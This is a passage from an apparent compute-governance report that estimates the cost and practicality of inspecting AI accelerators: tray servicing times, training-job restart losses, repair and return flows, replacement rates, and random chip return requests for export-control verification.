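Nvidia claims that the new Vera Rubin tray is up to 18 times faster to service, although operators still have to take it offline. It also claims that assembly time fell from nearly two hours to five minutes, and describes both assembly and service as up to 20 times faster (Nvidia). By mid-2026 the company had lowered the assembly time to one minute (Nvidia).

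Nvidia has also given a much smaller figure. When the company announced the new trays in January 2026, Boyle promised "3x faster servicing" in *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*.

Most of the larger numbers are for factory assembly. In a passage about automating production, Fast Company Middle East quotes an Nvidia executive who compares five minutes with two to three hours for putting a tray together. Tom's Hardware saw a demonstration in an Nvidia laboratory in which the parts of a tray slid together in minutes. The demonstration supports the claim about assembly, but a technician in a working data center also has to shut the tray down, pull it out, return it and test it.

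These other steps take about 80 minutes in the estimate above. If taking the old tray apart and putting it back together added two hours, the whole job would take 200 minutes. If the new design cut those two hours to five minutes, the job would take 85 minutes, which is 2.4 times faster. Even eliminating that work entirely would make the job only 2.5 times faster. Boyle's figure is therefore more plausible than the 18-fold one for a complete service visit, unless Nvidia also shortened the shutdown and testing.

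The improvement may be even smaller for someone who wants to see a chip. The midplane makes it quick to unplug the network and storage modules at the front of the tray, but Nvidia's claims do not cover removing the cooling plates from the accelerators, which is the slowest part of an inspection. Until someone publishes a timed removal, planners should assume that removing the plates takes as long on a Vera Rubin tray as on an older one.

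Nvidia's changes to the rack as a whole may matter more. According to Nvidia, technicians can replace a switch tray in a Vera Rubin rack while the rack keeps running, and the rack can work with several switch trays missing. Inspecting a switch that several customers share would therefore be much less disruptive. Lenovo's documents contain no such guarantee for the older GB300 switch trays. An operator with both models could let inspectors examine Vera Rubin switches at almost any time but ask them to wait for scheduled maintenance to examine GB300 switches.

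### Making racks easier to inspect

The cheapest change would be to print each accelerator's serial number in scannable form on the front of its tray. Inspectors could then do a first identity check without opening anything. They would still compare the number with an attestation reply, and with the marking on the package whenever a technician exposes it.

Manufacturers could also make the cooling plates easier to move. Lenovo's instructions for the GB200 NVL4 board mention folding the water loop, which suggests that a technician can lift connected plates aside without opening the coolant circuit. If a GB300 tray allowed this, an inspection could skip the coolant steps and probably the nitrogen test, cutting about an hour from the estimate above. A reusable pad between chip and plate would eliminate the cleaning step and one source of damage.

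Plug-in accelerators would help even more with laboratory work, since inspectors could take one chip and leave the other three. Chip designers have reasons to resist them, because soldered parts save space and shorten the connections between chips. Nvidia also seems to be moving toward larger units, with plans for a rack called Kyber that holds 144 accelerators, twice as many as today's racks (Nvidia).

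Standard trays are easier to compare against reference photographs. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects the largest cloud companies to have much less freedom to customize Vera Rubin racks than earlier ones. If every operator uses nearly the same tray, inspectors need only one set of photographs, and an unfamiliar part is more likely to indicate tampering. With the older, more varied trays, inspectors would first have to find out what each customer had ordered.

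Easier access also helps a cheater. The ten crews in the earlier example needed 25 hours to restore 250 altered trays. If the new design made them three times faster, they could finish in a little over eight hours, well within a day's notice. An operator whose trays are quicker to work on should therefore accept either shorter notice or cover seals that record every opening.

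## What removing accelerators costs a training run

If a spare tray is ready, removing a sampled tray from a GB300 rack leaves its slot empty for about 80 minutes, which loses about 5 GPU-hours. If the tray was part of a very large synchronous training job, the job can lose thousands of times as much, because every other accelerator in it stops too. The loss depends mainly on when the tray is removed and how quickly the job can restart.

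### What happens when a server drops out

If one server drops out of a synchronous job, the others wait for its results until a time limit expires or monitoring software finds the fault, and then the job stops. The operator's software finds a replacement server, rebuilds the connections between the accelerators and loads the last checkpoint. The job then repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

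*Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to recover, divides the time lost to a failure into detecting it, preparing a replacement and repeating lost steps. If these take R minutes in total and failures come F minutes apart on average, the share of time left for training is about 1 − R/F. A job that fails every 100 minutes and needs 10 minutes to recover trains 90% of the time.

The most detailed public figures for very large jobs come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each part of a restart took at several scales, up to about 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes when the job gave back all its GPUs and requested a new set, and much less when warm spares were waiting. Reconnection time grew with job size, from 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds for 98,000. The time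 to load the checkpoint and start the software was about the same at every scale.

The first training step after a restart is also slow. A normal step took about 20 seconds in Meta's job, but the first took several minutes because the software had to prepare data and compile code. Altogether, a restart took up to 10 minutes at the largest scale, even after Meta's engineers had worked to shorten it.

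Those 10 minutes do not appear to include repeating lost steps. Meta's newer system saves a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous job on the same schedule would lose an average of 50 steps if it stopped without warning, adding about 17 minutes of repeated work. An operator who knows a tray is about to come out can avoid almost all of the repeated work by saving a checkpoint first. Inspectors should always allow time for the save, which took only about 18 to 32 seconds in a smaller cluster described below.

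### How often large jobs stop anyway

Inspections would add to the interruptions that operators already deal with every day. Meta measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine a day for the whole job. The job's effective training time, the share of time it made progress, was still 95% to 97%.

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory were the most common cause, at 23%. Server maintenance caused another 6%, or about one interruption every two days. An operator that accepts these interruptions would find it hard to argue that a single one for an inspection is intolerable.

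Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each restart takes 10 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes for training between failures, an effective training time of 44%.

The 18-minute estimate is much shorter than the rate on the smaller job implies. If servers failed as often as they did on that job, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. An interruption every 18 minutes means 80 a day, nearly three times as many. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the estimate to production data but don't explain the difference. A larger job depends on more network equipment, including links between buildings, which might account for some of the difference.

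Other estimates are both above and below 18 minutes. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) and others report that Meta's earlier Llama 3 job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Scaled in proportion to 100,000 GPUs, that is about one every 30 minutes.

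A fourth figure comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers months of training on a much smaller cluster in South Korea, with 63 servers and 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Lablup makes the cluster's management software. The training job used 60 of the servers and ended abnormally about once every 56 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job with 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 16 minutes. Some of the recorded stops had nothing to do with hardware.

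The table shows how much the interval matters. Its last column assumes a method, described in the next section, that restarts only part of the job.

| Basis for the estimate | Time between stops with 100,000 GPUs | Effective time, whole job restarts | Effective time, one part restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's 480-GPU job, scaled up | 16 minutes | 38% | 78% |
| Salpekar and colleagues' estimate | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
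| Llama 3 job, scaled up | 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The 44% figure is thus near the pessimistic end, and an operator with more reliable hardware could do much better. The loss from one extra stop is the same in every row, however, because it depends on how long a restart takes, not on how often the job fails.

### Restarting only part of the job

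Meta's remedy is to divide the job into replicas, which are complete copies of the model that train on different data and combine their results after each step. The full-scale test used 12 replicas with 8,192 H100 GPUs each. When a server fails, the other 11 replicas drop the affected one and continue. The dropped replica gets a replacement server, restarts, copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica and rejoins the job. The job repeats only the failed step, so the age of the last checkpoint no longer matters.

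Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this cuts the complete stall from 10 minutes to 3. In each 18-minute period, the job runs with all 12 replicas for 8 minutes, stalls for 3 and runs with 11 replicas for 7. The effective training time is then (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%. Their printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which must be a misprint because it would give only 68%.

The 3-minute total stall is partly a projection, because it assumes that two untested fixes work. When the researchers shut down one replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes, then for roughly another 100 seconds when it rejoined. That total of about 4 minutes 40 seconds would put the effective training time at 72%. The researchers traced 90 seconds of the delay to a software bug and to a mechanism that prevents sudden changes in power use. They had found solutions to both but hadn't yet repeated the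 test, because the cluster was no longer available. A later version may shorten the stall further, since the system still waited 60 seconds before treating an unresponsive GPU as failed.

Training with a replica missing could in principle produce a worse model, because some steps use less data. In a test on 256 GPUs, researchers shut down up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps and found no distinguishable difference in the final models. Nobody has repeated the comparison at full scale, where it would be extremely expensive.

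The replicas also limit how much a removal in one building affects the others. Meta's test spanned four data center buildings. If the job were fully synchronous, pulling a tray in one building would stop the chips in the other three, even if the inspectors had no right to enter them. Meta keeps each replica within one building, so the other buildings would stall for only a few minutes.

### Smaller clusters can lose more time

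Few operators have Meta's engineering expertise, and some take much longer to restart a far smaller job. In Lablup's cluster, an abnormal stop lost an average of 0.98 hours of work because the operators saved checkpoints about every 2.2 hours for most of the run. Loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. Median downtime, including the time to find the fault and try again, was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours. Only four recoveries were automatic, so the comparison is rough.

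If an inspector had pulled a server from this job without warning, each of the 480 GPUs would have lost about 2.9 hours with an automatic restart. That is nearly 1,400 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 2,050 for a manual restart. If the operators had first saved a checkpoint and had a spare server ready, the main loss would have been the 31-minute reload, or about 250 GPU-hours. A few minutes' warning would therefore help this operator more than Meta, relative to the size of its job.

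Operators could also reduce the loss by saving more often. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × S × F), where S is the time a save takes and F is the average time between failures. With an 18-second save and 56 hours between failures, the best interval is about 45 minutes, a third of what the operators used for most of the run. They later shortened their interval to 81 minutes.

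A spare server helps only if it is ready to work. The cluster had only three spares, and the operators often assigned small jobs to them. The main job needed exactly 60 servers to start. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses, so servers couldn't rejoin the pool and automatic restarts failed for hours. Before an inspection, the operator should therefore run a short test job on each spare it plans to use.

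### One missing chip can idle a whole group

Some accelerators in a job depend on each other more closely than others. In tensor parallelism, engineers split each layer of the model across a group of chips that exchange data constantly, usually within one server or rack. If one chip fails, the whole group may be unusable until someone replaces that chip. Groups used to have about 8 chips, but racks with 72 linked accelerators allow much larger groups.

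Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, simulated GPU failures in a cluster of 32,000 GPUs. With GPUs in groups of 64, a failure of 0.1% of them reduced the usable part of the cluster to 94%. Simple probability gives the same result, because a group is usable only if all its GPUs work. If each has a 99.9% chance of working, all 64 work with probability 0.999 to the power 64, or about 94%. For groups of eight, the figure is above 99%. A disabled group can also hold up other groups that train the same replica, and nearly 10% of the GPUs may then contribute nothing.

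The plan for a site with 100,000 accelerators called for 22 deep examinations, which would remove 22 trays holding 88 accelerators. If each tray came from a different rack of 72 accelerators, and each rack ran as a single group, all 1,584 accelerators in those racks would be idle until the operator filled the empty slots with spare trays. An operator could also run a group of 64 in each rack, leaving two trays unused, so that the group could continue after losing one tray. This works only if the software can switch to the unused accelerators and the rack can run with a tray missing.

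Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group of chips keep training after some of them fail. In their simulations, this held the loss of training speed to about 3% even when many GPUs had failed, and to less than 1% if the rack could give the remaining chips extra power. Without this approach, they calculate that a job on 32,000 GPUs would need about 2,500 spares to keep going at full strength. They assumed that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, which they think may be optimistic. A chip sent to a laboratory could be away longer, so the operator has to plan to replace it.

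### The price of one removal

The table compares three ways inspectors could take one tray from a job running on 100,000 accelerators. The third assumes that a whole rack of 72 accelerators is idle for four hours while technicians swap the tray and test the rack. The prices use a rental rate of $10.85 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's B300, which EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives for November 28, 2026.

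| How the tray comes out | What stands idle | GPU-hours lost | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled, and the whole job restarts | 100,000 accelerators for 10 minutes | 16,700 | $181,000 |
| Unscheduled, and one replica restarts | 100,000 for 3 minutes, then one replica of about 8,300 for 7 more | 6,000 | $65,000 |
| During a restart already under way | 72 for 4 hours | 288 | $3,100 |

Removing the rack during an existing restart loses almost 60 times fewer GPU-hours than an unscheduled stop of the whole job. The job has to stop and reconnect anyway, so the operator restarts it with a spare rack in place of the sampled one. The sampled rack can return at a later restart. If the other trays in the rack can safely keep running, the loss may be closer to the 5 GPU-hours for a single slot, but Lenovo's instructions for the GB300 don't make clear whether they can.

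The loss in the first row would be larger if the job also had to repeat lost steps. Repeating an average of 17 minutes of work would add nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. Saving a checkpoint in 30 seconds would use about 830 GPU-hours, even if all the accelerators paused for it. Inspections should always leave the operator enough time to save a checkpoint first.

All three rows also assume that a spare is ready. Without one, Meta's method can lose more GPU-hours than a full restart. If a replica of about 8,300 accelerators had to wait four hours for its missing tray, it would lose around 33,000 GPU-hours, so the operator would do better to rearrange the whole job. If the operator samples a rack during a real failure, it needs two spares, one for the broken server and one for the sampled rack.

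The dollar figures are less stable than the GPU-hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, rents for the B200 had risen 120% since January. Since October 1, the cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 and $4.50 for an older H100 (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). At the H100 rate, the unscheduled stop would cost $75,000. Prices also vary with provider, type of service and contract, according to S&P Global Energy. A company that trains on 100,000 accelerators probably owns them or rents them under a long contract, so the on-demand price likely overstates its costs.

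Renting 100,000 B300s at the same rate would cost about $26 million a day. Even the unscheduled stop costs only 0.7% of that, so an operator could afford it once. The cost becomes a more serious objection if inspectors stop the job separately for each of many trays. They should take several trays at the same restart, since replacing ten servers stalls the job for about as long as replacing one.

A badly refitted tray could waste more computing time than any of these stops. Accelerators in a synchronous job wait for the slowest one, so a returned chip that overheats and slows the job by 1% wastes 24,000 GPU-hours a day. Such faults may not raise an alarm. Borrill describes how the connection between a chip and its server can fall back to its lowest speed, less than a twelfth of normal for one recent version, without reporting an error. An operator might notice only that training had slowed.

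Some faulty hardware also returns wrong numbers while appearing to work. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. Its engineers now run the same short training job repeatedly on a suspect server and look for results that differ. Operators could test a tray this way after inspectors have handled it and before it rejoins the main job. This would keep the tray's four accelerators out of the main job for longer, but an hour of testing uses only 4 GPU-hours.

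### Inference clusters and idle periods

Inspections usually cost less in clusters that run finished models for users (inference), because there is no training progress to lose. The operator stops sending new requests to a server, lets it finish the ones it has, and hands it over. If only one tray has to stop, the 5 GPU-hours lost are worth less than $60 at the B300 rate. Inspectors could come at night or whenever demand is low, when some accelerators may already be idle.

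Very large models make inference somewhat more like training, because one copy can occupy dozens of accelerators. If one accelerator fails, that whole copy may stop, but the other copies keep serving users. *ReviveMoE* (2026) is about recovering quickly from hardware failures in such large deployments. If a copy filled a rack of 72 accelerators and needed 10 minutes to restart without the sampled tray, the operator would lose 12 GPU-hours, compared with 16,700 for the large training job.

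An operator that runs both training and inference might ask inspectors to sample only from the inference cluster. Inspectors shouldn't agree, because a forbidden training run would use the training cluster. The two kinds of cluster can have different inspection schedules, but inspectors have to sample from both.

Training clusters have idle periods too, though not many. Lablup found that jobs using 60 servers occupied its cluster about 96.6% of the time over 73 days, leaving gaps that total about two and a half days. The longest job ran for more than nine days without interruption. The model developers also changed the training setup twice to work with longer texts. Planned changes like these are another good time to remove hardware. During a long gap, inspectors can open several racks without stopping anyone's work.

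Inspections disrupt training least during idle periods, but the operator decides when most of these occur. A cheater could therefore prepare for them, as with planned maintenance. Restarts after failures are safer times to inspect because nobody chooses when they happen or can predict them. In Lablup's analysis of 10 GPU failures, no single measurement among the hundreds the cluster recorded gave a consistent warning.

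### Does waiting for a restart give a cheater time?

Waiting for a convenient moment seems to bring back the problem of advance notice. If inspectors name a rack at noon and the job next restarts at three, the operator has three hours to hide what it did to that rack.

Inspectors can avoid interrupting the job by waiting until a server failure stops it, then immediately drawing their sample of racks. They walk to those racks while the job restarts on the others. The operator's software needs only the rack numbers to leave them out. An operator would gain nothing by faking a failure, because the racks are drawn afterward.

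At the largest sites, the wait for a restart would be short. If restarts come at random every 18 minutes on average, the chance of one within an hour is 96%. If they come every 50 minutes, the chance is 70% within an hour and 97% within three. Inspectors could take three trays at each restart and collect all 22 in about two and a half to seven hours. Meta's 32,000-GPU job restarted about every two and a half hours, so the same work would take most of a day.

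Waiting for the job to stop on its own doesn't work on small clusters. Lablup's job stopped about every 56 hours, so inspectors on a two-day visit would have had a 43% chance of seeing no stop. The inspectors and the operator should agree on a maximum wait, such as three hours. If the job hasn't stopped by then, the inspectors draw their racks and the operator saves a checkpoint and restarts the job. The deadline also prevents the operator from stalling by claiming that no convenient moment has come.

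At a site with several buildings, inspectors may need ten minutes or more to reach a rack, and someone could reach it before them. They could post a person or a camera in each hall before the draw. They could also name the rack earlier, seal its trays while the trays are running, and wait for a restart. Nobody could pull a tray without breaking its seal, and working on a circuit board takes far longer than a few unobserved minutes.

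Sealing early is less effective against altered firmware, because a seal can't prevent remote changes and attestation may not reveal them. To check firmware, inspectors should therefore draw the sample at the last moment and disconnect the rack from all networks as soon as it has left the training job, even if that means taking fewer trays.

Inspectors should also sample from the site's complete inventory, not just the servers in the current job. Operators often keep certain servers out of large jobs for ordinary reasons. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, mostly because operators suspected they were slow and gave them small jobs instead. Inspectors who sampled only from the main job would rarely have seen those three. A cheater could hide altered servers in the same way and use a record of poor performance to explain their exclusion.

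## Using repairs and returned chips as inspection opportunities

Data centers regularly remove failed or replaced hardware. Some of it returns to service after testing, and some goes to repair depots and manufacturers. Inspectors could use this return flow to examine machines that have already stopped working.

### From fault report to scrap

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. Monitoring software takes a server offline when something looks wrong, and stress tests then run for many hours. A server that passes returns to service. If the server fails, software identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is probably faulty, and a technician follows a fixed plan for that type of part. For a processor, the technician first removes and reinserts it, then tries a new one, and finally replaces the motherboard. The server repeats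 the tests after each attempt, and experts take over if too many attempts fail.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tries to act before a GPU breaks down. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts failures from temperature, power use and error counts. After an alert, the operator moves the work to other machines and tests the server. Hardware with a confirmed fault goes to repair or back to the manufacturer, while servers with no confirmed fault return to work or stay under observation.

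A broken server can wait a long time for repair. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on one training cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the accelerators. At the repair depot, technicians fix the part or send it on to the manufacturer. The part may come back as a spare, possibly for a different customer, or end up as scrap.

| Stage | What an inspector could examine | Extra cost to the operator |
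|---|---|---|
| Server offline for tests | Seals and, if the chip still works, its attestation reply | Almost none |
| Technician opens the tray | Circuit board, with the cooling plates still on | About half an hour |
| Tray waits for repair | The same, without time pressure | Almost none |
| Repair depot | Chip packages, after the depot removes the plates | A slower repair |
| Repaired part returns as a spare | Identity, firmware and new seals | Almost none |
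| Scrap | The silicon, through destructive examination | The scrap value |

The tests at the start of a repair can leave plenty of time for an inspection. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the servers whose GPUs were silently computing wrong results (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025)). Scrapped chips offer the best value for inspection, because cutting open a dead chip costs the operator almost nothing. But a dead chip can't respond to an attestation request, and a laboratory can't run most electrical tests on it.

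These costs are low for the operator but not for the inspectorate. Hardware fails at unpredictable times, so the inspectorate needs either someone on site or a guarded room where failed trays wait for the next visit. ByteDance's failure-prediction software might help a team based nearby. In tests on four types of fault, its median warning came 17 to 36 hours before the repair ticket. However, it caught only 33% to 80% of the failures, and the operator would control the alerts.

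Inspectors could also examine the boards and apply the first seals when servers are new. Google tests each server after assembly and before it runs any workloads, so inspecting at that point would not interrupt anyone.

### Who keeps the failed part

Under many server support contracts, the manufacturer ships a working part first, and the customer has to send back the failed one by a deadline or pay for it. The failed part then belongs to the manufacturer. These returns help inspectors because they bring hardware from many customers to a few depots that already have the right tools.

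Customers with sensitive data can often pay to keep failed parts. The server maker HPE sells one service for failed drives and a broader one for other parts that may hold data. Dell offers similar services. Some customers shred the parts they keep, which protects the data but destroys any evidence of tampering.

Operators have a much stronger security reason to keep or destroy failed drives than failed accelerators, because an accelerator's memory normally loses its data soon after the power goes off. An inspection agreement could therefore let operators keep or shred their drives but require them to return every failed accelerator to the manufacturer. If an operator insisted on destroying an accelerator, inspectors would need the chance to examine it first and then watch its destruction.

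### How many accelerators come back

Nobody publishes a reliable replacement rate for large training sites. The best direct count is in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100 GPUs in 895 days because the chips no longer started up, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. The combined replacement rate is about 0.45% a year.

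Meta's training jobs suggest much higher rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of one job's 419 unexpected interruptions to GPU issues of all kinds. In Borrill's breakdown, faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of the interruptions and GPU memory caused 17.2%, about 198 in total. If each of these had hit a different chip and led to a replacement, Meta would have been replacing about 8% of the job's GPUs a year.

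| Fleet | What happened | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | 4 replacements | 895 days | 0.36% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 2 replacements | 146 days | 0.82% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 205 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory | About 74 days | 3.2% |
| ByteDance, more than 10,000 GPUs | 40 confirmed alerts for one type of memory fault | One month | At most 4.8% |
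| Meta's Llama 3 job, up to 16,384 GPUs | About 198 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory | 54 days | 8.2% |

Only the Delta rows are counts of replacements. For the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues report the number of interruptions, and the 74 days follow from their daily rate. ByteDance's figure leaves out other types of fault and any failure its software missed.

Most faults don't lead to a replacement. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and operators replaced four of the GPUs in the same period. Lablup lists seven GPU error codes from its 504-GPU cluster, and the standard response to each is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. One bad chip can also interrupt a job many times before anyone finds it.

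Differences in how heavily operators use the chips probably explain some of the remaining gap. Delta's H100s were busy only about 20% of the time early on, while chips in a large training job run almost continuously. Memory capacity also matters. Delta's H100s had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 89,000 hours per GPU, compared with once every 283,000 hours for the A100s, which have less than half as much memory. The B200s in Lablup's cluster have twice as much memory as Delta's H100s, so error rates could rise further.

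Chance could also explain much of the difference. If replacements happen at random, two H100 replacements in 146 days are consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 3% a year, and the upper end is close to the rate for Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

*ReviveMoE* cites an even higher failure rate from IBM, 2% to 5% of hardware a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. That would be 24% to 60% a year, but the rate probably covers whole servers and all their parts.

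For a busy training site, a return rate of 3% a year seems a reasonable working guess. A site with 100,000 accelerators would then return about 3,000 a year, compared with 450 at Delta's rate. If the site uses GB300 racks, where the smallest removable unit is a tray of four accelerators, each failure could send three other accelerators to the depot as well, for a total of up to 12,000 a year.

### Why returned chips are a biased sample

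Inspecting returned chips may not catch an operator that cheats, because the operator chooses which chips to return. Suppose it has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, about 3,000 will fail, including about 30 altered ones. The operator can leave those 30 switched off, repair them itself or report them as scrap, and return the other 2,970 as usual. Inspectors could examine every returned chip and find nothing wrong. They wouldn't notice the missing 30 either, because the number of failures varies by more than that from year to year.

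Gaps in the repair records do not prove cheating, because honest operators also keep bad hardware in service. In two of its research clusters, Meta found 40 servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but that its health checks and repair procedures had missed. They made up 1.2% of one cluster and 1.7% of the other (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024)).

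Even when nobody is cheating, returned chips differ from the rest of the fleet, because hard use, heat and manufacturing flaws make some chips fail sooner. Tampering might also cause early failures, for instance if someone refits a cooling plate badly. Altered chips would then be more likely to be returned, but inspectors can't assume that a cheater will make such mistakes.

Inspecting returned chips works much better for finding tampering that the operator doesn't know about. If someone altered chips at the factory or during shipping, the operator has no reason to hold them back. Suppose 1% of the chips arrived altered and fail as often as the others. Examining 230 returned chips would then give a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided inspectors can recognize the alteration. A site that returns 3,000 chips a year would return that many in four weeks, while a site with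 Delta's replacement rate would take about six months.

### Can inspectors correct the bias?

The most effective remedy is to add healthy chips that inspectors draw at random from the site's inventory. These go to the depot with the failed chips and get the same examination. If the depot's staff don't know which trays came from the draw, they can't treat them differently. Inspectors have to seal each tray as soon as they name it, so that the operator can't restore an altered tray before it is examined.

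Failed chips can't substitute for randomly drawn ones, so the random draw has to be large enough on its own. Drawing 230 chips would add about 8% to returns of 3,000 chips a year, but 51% to returns of 450. The operator loses little computing time if a spare fills each slot, but it has to send away working hardware that may come back damaged.

Inspectors also need to check replacement parts. An operator that replaces 3% of its accelerators a year will have replaced about 14% of them within five years, and at 8% a year, about 35%. Seals applied when the site opened don't cover these newer chips, so an operator could bring in altered chips as ordinary replacements. Inspectors could record each new serial number, request an attestation reply and seal the tray before it goes into a rack. They could also open a few spares at random, which wouldn't interrupt any workloads.

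Inspectors who compare fault logs with returned parts have reason to question a chip that comes back with no logged fault, but a logged fault with no returned chip is normal. Delta, for example, had 14,821 errors and four replacements. Wen and colleagues add that technicians sometimes record the wrong repair, and that when they reseat several parts at once, it is hard to tell which one was faulty. At ByteDance, only 41% of repair tickets concerned hardware. The operator also keeps the logs and could invent a fault for any chip it wanted to explain away.

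A chip's history of attestation replies is a better record than the fault log to compare with depot arrivals. If inspectors hold a copy, they can see when the chip last replied and how long afterwards it reached the depot. A chip that stopped replying in March and hasn't arrived by June needs an explanation, whatever the fault log contains.

Penalties for missing chips would make false reports more expensive. At a rental rate of $10.85 an hour, a B300 rented out all year earns about $95,000, so a much smaller fine wouldn't deter a smuggler. A licensed buyer that wants to grow might fear a different penalty more, such as losing several new chips from its next shipment for each missing one.

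Broken chips leave remains, so it is fairer for regulators to demand those remains, and to judge the rare theft or shipping loss case by case, than to forgive a small number of losses. An allowance of 0.1% a year would let a site with 100,000 accelerators lose 100 of them each year without penalty, and a cheater would use the full allowance.

A smuggler could also fake the remains of a diverted chip by buying a dead accelerator, putting the diverted chip's serial number on it and handing it in as scrap. Since a dead chip can't be identified electronically, the depot would have to check the markings on the package under the cooling plate, and perhaps have a laboratory examine it further. The smuggler would still need one dead chip for every working chip diverted.

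### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to inspect chips without routinely visiting the data center. BIS would keep a registry of controlled chips and their owners and draw serial numbers from it at random. The owner of a chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using a carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS. Staff there would check the chip's identifiers against export records and return the chip. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

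The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. Meeting it doesn't prove this, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes under six hours and a single accelerator fits in a suitcase. A smuggler could bring back one or two chips this way, but would have to pull each one out of a working machine and get it past customs. The carrier's records would at least show where it collected the parcel.

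Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centers already make. They start from Delta's replacement rate, which works out to about nine swaps a year for 2,000 chips. BIS would need about 22 returns, more than twice the normal yearly number of swaps, to have a 90% chance of finding a diversion of 10% of those chips. For a diversion of 1%, it would need about 217.

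The claim is more plausible for large fleets, because the number of ordinary swaps grows with fleet size while the number of requests stays about the same. The table shows how much 22 requests a year would add.

| Fleet | Normal swaps at 0.45% a year | Added by 22 requests | Normal swaps at 3% a year | Added by 22 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips | 9 | 244% | 60 | 37% |
| 20,000 chips | 90 | 24% | 600 | 4% |
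| 100,000 chips | 450 | 5% | 3,000 | 0.7% |

Even for the small fleet, the lost computing time is minor. If each of the 22 chips is away for a week without a replacement, the owner loses about 3,700 GPU-hours, or 0.02% of what 2,000 chips can supply in a year. Avellar and Grunewald are therefore probably right that the burden is light, although the comparison with normal swaps doesn't show this.

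BIS could make fewer requests if it suspected large diversions. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe thousands of replica servers. If half of a fleet is gone, BIS has a 94% chance of selecting at least one missing chip in four requests. BIS could also draw from all the controlled chips in a country at once. If there were 50,000, and one company had smuggled out its entire stock of 2,000, a draw of 22 would have about a 59% chance of including one of that company's chips.

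Return requests are much less effective against tampering. At an hour per altered tray, as in the earlier example, a single crew could restore all 22 trays within a day and ship them on time. To prevent this, the notice period would have to shrink to almost nothing, or someone would have to seal the trays before the owner learned which ones BIS wanted.

The scheme works best where an accelerator is a separate card or module that a technician can unplug. With a GB300, the owner has to drain and ship a whole 29-kilogram tray. The other three accelerators on the tray add little evidence because a smuggler would probably divert whole trays, so BIS could register and sample trays instead of individual accelerators.

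A fleet of 2,000 accelerators in GB300 racks has 500 trays, so an owner who followed Lenovo's advice to keep 2% as spares would have ten spare trays. The owner couldn't meet 22 inspection requests at once without leaving slots empty, but could manage two a month.

An embassy would also struggle to test a tray. Avellar and Grunewald want trained staff who can spot replicas and swapped serial numbers, but to get an attestation reply, the staff would need to power on the tray, which draws around seven kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Without a test rack, they could only read labels, which a smuggler can fake. It would make more sense to send the trays to a manufacturer's depot, with a government inspector present because the manufacturer has a commercial interest in its customers passing inspection.

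Avellar and Grunewald propose reducing the disruption further with a reserve of controlled chips that BIS would lend out while it holds the originals. This would work for simple cards, but for rack-scale systems BIS would have to stock complete trays of each model with compatible firmware. Some operators would also refuse to connect a foreign government's tray to their customers' machines for fear that it had been tampered with.

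## Keeping custody of a chip from rack to laboratory

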